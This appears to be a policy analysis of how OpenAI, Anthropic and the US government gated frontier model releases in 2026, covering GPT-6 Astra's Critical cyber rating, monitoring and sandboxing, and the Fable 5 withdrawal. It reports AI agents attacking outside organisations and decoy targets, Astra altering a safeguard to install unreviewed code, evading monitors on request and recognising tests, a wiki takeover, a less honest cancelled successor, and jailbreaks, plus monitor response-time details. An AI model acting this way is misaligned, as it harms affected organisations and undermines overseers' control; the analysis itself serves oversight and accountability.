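OpenAI tested its safeguards after the attack and concluded that those on its public products would have prevented it. If that is right, the test lacked protections that were in place for customers. The Anthropic tests that went wrong also lacked protections that customers had. Without them, safety during a test depends almost entirely on how well the test environment is isolated.

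OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

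The pause was sensible, but no capability threshold had triggered it. OpenAI had planned what to do if a test showed that a model was dangerous, but it learned of this danger from an accident.

### Acting on a suspicion

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model can qualify as Critical either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on such systems from only a general goal.

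OpenAI began treating Astra as Critical before it had proof that the model met either condition, and spent almost four weeks finding out whether it did. This is the right way to use an uncertain test result at a gate, because a company that waits for certainty continues the dangerous work in the meantime.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI did everything its framework demanded. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The rule for a Critical model is stricter and calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted only the work on Astra that did not meet the security controls it announced on 7 August.

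If those controls counted as the specification, OpenAI satisfied the rule within a day of its first suspicion; otherwise, it should have halted more than it did. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, so the work was still under way. These announcements don't show when OpenAI decided its specification was adequate.

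### Isolation and monitoring

Under the new rules, any work that runs code written by a model needs a stronger sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can reach. OpenAI also separated risky work from the internet, so that breaching one barrier should not be enough to escape. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced the number of standing permissions and encrypted Astra's saved versions. It planned to have its own models continuously attack these barriers to look for gaps.

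On 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold because OpenAI had not moved them to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety research first, which makes sense because researchers needed to study Astra before the company could decide what to do with it.

The second safeguard is monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

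A model could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detected suspicious activity. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra took up to 12 hours to find and exploit a flaw in an operating system, so an hour's delay would leave plenty of time to interrupt a similar attack. But that delay might be too long to stop a model from deleting files or copying data.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot. Training also uses computing power to update the model, so monitoring adds a smaller percentage to the training total.

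OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in an evaluation. For Astra, it requires the monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The framework did not require such safeguards during development for Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. The improvised extension to models at Sol's level may be the most valuable change, because a model at that level had already caused an accident.

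OpenAI has given two accounts of why it made these changes, and the second fits the dates better. According to Forlini, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI introduced strict controls after the incident to fix weaknesses the incident had revealed, and strengthened them again once it suspected that Astra was Critical.

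OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to.

### A test before staff can use the model

OpenAI also introduced what it calls a blocking alignment evaluation, which tests whether a new version of Astra behaves as intended. The version must pass these tests and then go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI's staff can use it widely as a coding agent.

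This test is the closest thing in OpenAI's process to a nuclear plant's hold point, and it applies at a stage that outsiders rarely see. But OpenAI writes the test, runs it and decides whether the model has passed. The company described the test without giving a pass mark, so readers cannot judge how strict it is.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run it had held back since the incident, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. The larger runs were for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI had paused them while it raised the safety and security standards for their training environments. It was therefore building Astra's successors again four days before it publicly confirmed that Astra was Critical, and six days before it released Astra. The framework allowed this if adequate safeguards were in place, and OpenAI said they were.

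Outsiders had little basis for checking that claim. When OpenAI described the new rules on 18 August, it had not yet published a full technical account of the July attack. Forlini noted that it was difficult to say whether the rules were adequate without one. OpenAI later published a technical report.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and on long exercises that its experts supervised. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one it had learned about in training.

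OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had asked it to find and that the software's developers did not know about.

The expert exercises come closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in, with up to 64 copies working together. The experts could step in for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into a version that lacked some of the normal protections after 29 hours, then adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. In a separate exercise, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

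An outside security company, Irregular, also tested Astra. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI's experts described success against one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results are also weaker than the definition seems to require. OpenAI could have argued from this evidence that Astra was only High, but it chose the more cautious rating, Critical. Its framework gave it some reason to prefer High, because a Critical rating triggers burdensome requirements. By 1 September, however, OpenAI had put most of the new safeguards in place and believed they were good enough for release, so the rating itself added little delay.

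OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into because their makers might not have fixed them yet. This is the right decision, but it means outsiders have to take the two most important results on trust. Irregular's tests independently support the claim of a large improvement, though not the exact rating.

Astra's other ratings were lower. OpenAI treated the model as High for biological and chemical weapons after it passed three of four indicative thresholds, though two of those were on tests that may have become too easy. OpenAI rated it below High for AI self-improvement.

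### How well the safeguards did in tests

The Critical rating obliged OpenAI to guard against criminals who want to use Astra and against Astra attacking something on its own initiative. OpenAI tested for both, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on each of these measures:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disallowed requests for help with hacking | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked a decoy system instead of its assigned target | 55.4% | 0% |
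| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Kept trying after a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The refusal figures come from requests that attacker programs wrote to trick OpenAI's earlier models. They are weak evidence of how often either model would refuse an ordinary criminal, and these requests make GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it would in normal use. To check that Astra had learned more than a list of known tricks, OpenAI took half of the requests from an attacker program it had not used in training.

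A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection on its own. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI's public products add filters that can block answers the model agrees to give, and the company can restrict or ban accounts that keep trying. Four outside firms tested the model together with these safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, and the company added protections against them.

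OpenAI created the decoy test in response to the July attack. It took some of the hardest problems from the same kind of hacking test and placed an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, often attacked the forbidden target, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but the test used only two kinds of decoy.

The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result in a similar situation. It gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

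Clear instructions therefore help a great deal, but accidents tend to happen when someone has forgotten to give them. Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behavior. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are simulated. But models from other companies have mistaken real systems for simulations, as in the Anthropic incidents.

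Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same difficulty interpreting good results. In its tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo, which had three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

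OpenAI replayed past coding requests from its own staff and had a monitor grade what Astra did with them. The monitor raised 34 serious flags, including one for a task in which Astra altered a safeguard so that it could install code that nobody had reviewed. That is about 1 serious flag per 1,600 tasks, so a million tasks would produce about 630 at the same rate.

The monitor has a more severe category, for actions that form part of a larger plan against the user's or developer's intentions, and it put none of the 54,218 tasks there. By the rule of three, this result is still consistent with as many as 55 cases per million tasks, even if the simulation is realistic and the monitor misses nothing.

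On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasise some of these limits. It added that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere. The correction is welcome, but people deciding whether to rely on Astra needed it at release.

### The release

OpenAI told the public about the Critical rating two days before it released the model. On 1 September it was still testing its safeguards with a new round of attacks. As OpenAI's framework provides, the Safety Advisory Group then made its recommendation and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They relied on an internal report, which the system card only summarizes.

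OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that the aim was to let businesses deal with weaknesses in their software. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it planned to give paying ChatGPT users and developers access "over the coming days". A few days is long enough to catch an obvious fault but far too short for most software repairs.

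OpenAI relied more on limiting what people could do with the model. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Wider access was to follow through *Daybreak Blue*, a level of OpenAI's trusted-access programme for verified defenders. Ordinary users got a version that refuses most such work. In OpenAI's tests, this version completed 2.4% of requests to write code proving that a flaw can be exploited, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Approved defenders also faced limits. With Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced hacking requests.

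This approach separates Astra's most dangerous skill from the rest of the model, so an accountant can use Astra before every browser is secure, provided that the refusals and filters work. If they fail, the few days' head start will have achieved little.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring for unintended behaviour to outside customers. The system can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. For some developer requests, however, OpenAI can raise an alert but cannot connect one request to the next or stop the work automatically. The company also acknowledges that a harmful action may happen before the monitor intervenes.

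Evidence of another incident emerged around the time of the release. Fortune (2026) reported that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. This was minor compared with the hacking of five organisations, but it mattered because OpenAI was asking the public to trust its account of how its agents behaved inside the company.

Exposure kept growing after the release. On 29 September OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. OpenAI was right to document the change, because an agent that works continuously has more opportunities to do something unexpected than one that answers a single request.

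### A second pause and a cancelled model

OpenAI paused training for a second time in September, within weeks of restarting its large run. On 28 September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, because the model was less honest than its predecessor and worse at staying within what people had authorised it to do.

No threshold in OpenAI's framework required this, because the thresholds concern dangerous abilities, and a model can become less honest without becoming better at hacking. But the case for releasing Astra had depended heavily on its good behaviour. OpenAI described alignment as the "primary lever" against harmful actions by the model itself, with monitoring as an additional safeguard. A successor that had similar hacking skills but was less likely to stay within its limits would have weakened the most important part of that case.

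Of the decisions in this sequence, the cancellation is the best evidence that OpenAI's gates can stop a model, because the company gave up a product rather than delaying work that later resumed, as it had in the earlier pauses. The cancellation also shows that OpenAI was applying a broader standard than its written one. That was good for safety in this case, but outsiders cannot hold a company to an unwritten standard. The public also cannot compare GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour with its predecessor's, because OpenAI never released the model to them.

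The cancellation did not cover the whole GPT-6.1 family. On 26 October, OpenAI published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another member, GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum includes tests of whether the model respects restrictions and whether it deceives users, two areas close to those where GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse.

### GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. This time it gave paying users and developers both models on the first day instead of starting with selected organisations, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

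EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons. In September, OpenAI had rated only the flagship Critical and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol High. Eleven weeks after the first Critical release, the rating also applied to a model that OpenAI sells for everyday work at a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's price, and a lower price usually leads to more use and therefore more exposure.

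GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra had not. The gap may have been fairly small. Fortune reported in September that, as of mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work. OpenAI also said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". A model could meet that goal without reaching High, which requires help equivalent to a capable mid-career engineer, but it would be getting close.

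OpenAI tightened its safeguards against hacking for this release and warned that the stricter rules might interfere with some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for skipping the limited first stage. By November it had run a Critical model in public for more than two months, with filters and monitors that it had been able to adjust. That experience is good evidence about the filters and monitors but weaker evidence about how a new model will behave, since GPT-6.1 Astra had just turned out to be less trustworthy than its predecessor. A few days with selected users would have been a small burden for OpenAI and might have exposed an obvious regression, though probably not a rare one.

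## Who outside the company can test or stop a release?

Outside testers examine many frontier models before release, but only with the developer's permission and usually for a few days or weeks. They can report what they find but cannot stop the release. Governments have more power over releases. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic cut off access to two models it had released three days earlier, then got OpenAI to hold back a third model.

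### What outside testers receive

METR, Apollo Research and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do much of the outside testing.

Testers often get an unfinished model. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released. If a company keeps training a model after the tests, the results may no longer apply. Testers' access can also be limited. The outside groups that tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 had "black-box" access, meaning they could send requests and read the answers but could not examine how the model produced them.

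CAISI can get access to models that ordinary customers don't have. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Under the agreements, companies may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can then measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed.

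The public learns less than the testers do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing the results. Private testers may also need permission to publish. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement to test GPT-5, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report.

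### How long testers have

All the testing periods below are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

| Model and release date | Tester | Stated period | Working days (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
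| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11–15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Up to 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
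| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days | Up to 3 |

Every row except the last comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines*, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. Its compiler used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results, so a few figures may be wrong. It leaves out tests of undisclosed length, which could have been longer or shorter than those listed.

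GPT-5 came closest to the EU's figure. METR received its first version of the model 20 working days before the release, but METR's evaluation took three weeks. Evaluators also may not work on a model for the whole time they have access to it. CAISI's one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming.

Shortening the access period cuts the time left for testing by an even larger proportion, because some of the work takes the same time however long the period is. Suppose a team needs two days to connect its tests to a new model and two days to check the results. It can test for 16 days of a 20-day period, but for only one day of a five-day period.

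A company can partly make up for this by using more testers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that government bodies, private groups and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in the weeks before its June 2026 release. A hundred people could do 3,000 hours of work in a week. Adding testers works well in a search for jailbreaks, because people can try different attacks at the same time. It helps less when one experiment must finish before anyone can design the next.

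### Apollo declines to give a verdict

Apollo received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Its first tests found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's outputs often mentioned that someone seemed to be testing it, so Apollo could not tell whether it would behave as well in real use. Finding out would have required new experiments, which Apollo expected to take a significant amount of time to develop. Apollo decided to give no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

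Apollo was right to decline, since readers could easily have taken a weak assessment as an endorsement. But its decision did not delay the release, and the system card covered the missing assessment in a paragraph.

### What the law requires before release

The main laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to assess their models and disclose what they find. Only the EU's law lets a regulator take a model off the market.

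| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties if their revenue exceeds $500 million | Large developers, defined much as in California |
| **In force** | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
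| **Duties before release** | Test the model, and assess and reduce serious risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and information about each new model |
| **Highest fine** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| **Can the regulator stop a release?** | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No | No |

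The European Commission exercises its power mainly after release. It can evaluate a model and demand that the company restrict or withdraw it, but a company does not need its approval to launch. Companies that sign the code of practice must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They can sometimes take up to 15 more business days, so the public may get the model before the AI Office gets the full evidence. The code also calls for independent outside testing, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified tester.

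California's SB 53 requires a large developer's report on a new model to say how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by reporting that there were none. The law also makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework, which turns some voluntary promises into enforceable ones. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, as Anthropic did four times between March and July 2026.

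In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version the governor negotiated dropped that ban.

A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could face an EU fine of $600 million, 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. California's fine is unlikely to make such a company delay an important model, though a public lawsuit might. Regulators have had little time to use these powers. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing its law to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

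### A voluntary federal review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would set the classified threshold at which a model counted as a "covered frontier model". A developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

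The order sets a maximum review period of 30 days, so a three-day review would satisfy it. The EU code's figure is a minimum, though it is close to the same length, since 30 days contain about 21 working days.

Developers can also decline to take part. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance". The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow or the time allowed was too short.

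### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government used a much stronger power ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and Mythos 5 had fewer.

In a letter Anthropic received on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to end access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it ended access for all users.

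The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, a major supplier of Anthropic's computing power, reported that they had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

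Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos 5 came back more slowly, and Quartz (2026) reported on 9 July that only a narrow set of American organisations had it.

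Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises are probably the most lasting result of the episode, because they give government testers a bigger role in future releases.

### Was the government right to intervene?

The administration had some reason to act quickly. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities, and Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that officials also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. When a safeguard seems to have failed, it makes sense to suspend access before investigating, much as OpenAI treated Astra as Critical before it had proof.

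Officials also said they had lost trust in the company. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official accused Anthropic of not taking seriously requests to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

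The two sides also disagreed about what Amazon had found. Fox Business reported that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, while Anthropic said it exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The public evidence supports Anthropic's account. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other public models don't also pose. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published evidence against this account.

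A suspension of a day or two would be easier to defend than one of 19 days, because Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and the government could have checked that claim quickly.

Nationality was also a poor way to decide who could use the models. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a foreign engineer at Anthropic who could help repair it. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organised by Stamos, asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes their complaint that it had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

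Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so recalling models over them would halt almost all new releases. It has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
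- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

Amazon's technique would score very low on the first question if weaker models could do the same work. A scale like this would give officials and companies a common basis for a decision, though companies have an interest in setting a high threshold for a recall. Governments would need their own testers to check the scores.

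### The legal basis

The executive order could not have authorised the directive, because it ruled out using its provisions to impose mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department relied on export controls instead. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of such powers against a particular frontier model.

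The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. The legal website Just Security considered the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity, which the department has done fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Export rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", which would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's employees.

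It is less clear that using a chatbot counts as an export. A user of Fable 5 receives its answers, not the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the directive targeted the models and did not identify any controlled information in their answers. Commerce may have been worried about answers the models might give later, but its own export office has said that potential access to controlled technology does not count as releasing it.

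In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The controls ended after 18 days, leaving the question unresolved.

Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process. That would be considerably better than a letter sent on a Friday evening, because a company could learn the standard in advance and challenge a decision without having to guess the reasons for it.

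### Customer-by-customer approval

OpenAI was the next company to face restrictions. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 Sol to go to a short list of partners first and would be "approving access customer by customer". According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

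OpenAI complied and announced the preview two days later, with about 20 approved customers whose names it did not publish. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on two browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI objected to making this kind of approval the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders. It accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a wide release.

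CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff travelled to Washington to answer its questions. According to Quartz, Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The Commerce Department then approved a general release, which began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

This worked more like a real gate than most of the private testing did, because government testers had access and time, and OpenAI waited for their answer. The delay was short and probably did the company little harm. But the technology news site The Decoder pointed out that there were still no binding standards for such releases. Nobody outside the process could tell what Sol had to do to pass.

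Complying with the request was also not entirely voluntary in practice. The government had just forced OpenAI's main rival to shut down two models, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

### Secret criteria and favouritism

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company who gets access to the newest AI model" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Whoever chooses the first 20 customers also gives them a commercial advantage over their competitors.

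The government also had conflicts of interest. While reviewing Sol, it was discussing taking a stake in OpenAI, and Altman confirmed on release day that the talks were continuing. It was also fighting Anthropic in court over the military use of Claude. Neither fact proves that officials favoured one company, and officials restricted both. But Anthropic lost a model already on sale, while OpenAI could negotiate before its launch. Published criteria would help outsiders judge whether the government's reasons were technical.

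The administration finished the framework for its voluntary reviews in early August and kept it private. A White House official said that not everything unclassified needs to be published widely, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports critics' fears that the government may be quietly choosing who gets a head start.

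The government has a sound reason to classify the hacking tests. If the tests were public, developers could train their models to do well on them and attackers could learn what the government fears. That reason does not justify hiding the procedure, the deadlines or the rules for choosing partners.

Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. These rules would be a rare outside check on internal use. However, officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, which staff may already have been using for weeks.

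In October the White House and several leading companies added a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left important questions unanswered.

The August framework also excludes open models. This avoids a dispute over whether the government may restrict publication, and open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. But nobody can recall open weights once they are released, so a review before release would be most valuable for these models.

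## Have AI companies kept their promises?

AI companies have kept many of the safety promises that outsiders can check, though sometimes late. Many other promises are too vague to check or concern work that outsiders never see. Whether a company kept a promise is also a separate question from how demanding the promise was and whether keeping it made anyone safer.

A company that keeps a weak promise can be less safe than one that breaks a stricter promise. A landlord who promises to test the smoke alarms every ten years can easily do so, but the tenants may spend most of the decade with dead batteries. Tenants are much safer with a landlord who promises monthly tests and skips two a year, even though that landlord has broken a promise.

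### How demanding are the safety frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with standard practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, depending on how firmly and precisely the company had committed itself. Companies scored lower for writing that they "may" do something than for writing that they "will".

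The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%.

| Area (each counts for a quarter) | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
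| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing framework for each criterion. Its overall score would be 54%, three times the median.

The frameworks are especially weak on how much risk a company will accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining this in terms outsiders could verify. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would qualify, whereas the British safety regulator gives figures such as a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death. Nine companies scored zero on committing to look for kinds of risk they had not thought of, and the other three scored at most 10%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

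It may be unfair to judge a young industry's risk analysis by the standards of nuclear power, since nobody yet has good methods for estimating the risks of frontier AI. The low governance scores are harder to excuse, because a company doesn't need new science to appoint a risk officer or hire an auditor, and banks have done both for decades.

The study covers only what the companies wrote, so a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful company with a vague one. A company could also earn points for setting a threshold far too high, because the researchers checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was good. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its framework, which came third.

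Anthropic's winning score is also out of date. It is for the May 2025 version of the company's policy, which still included the commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

Two other companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments. Google DeepMind had given doubling the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but its new version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that the companies may have had good reasons but did not clearly explain them. Because weaker promises are easier to keep, such changes make a company's record of keeping them look better.

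### The AI Safety Index

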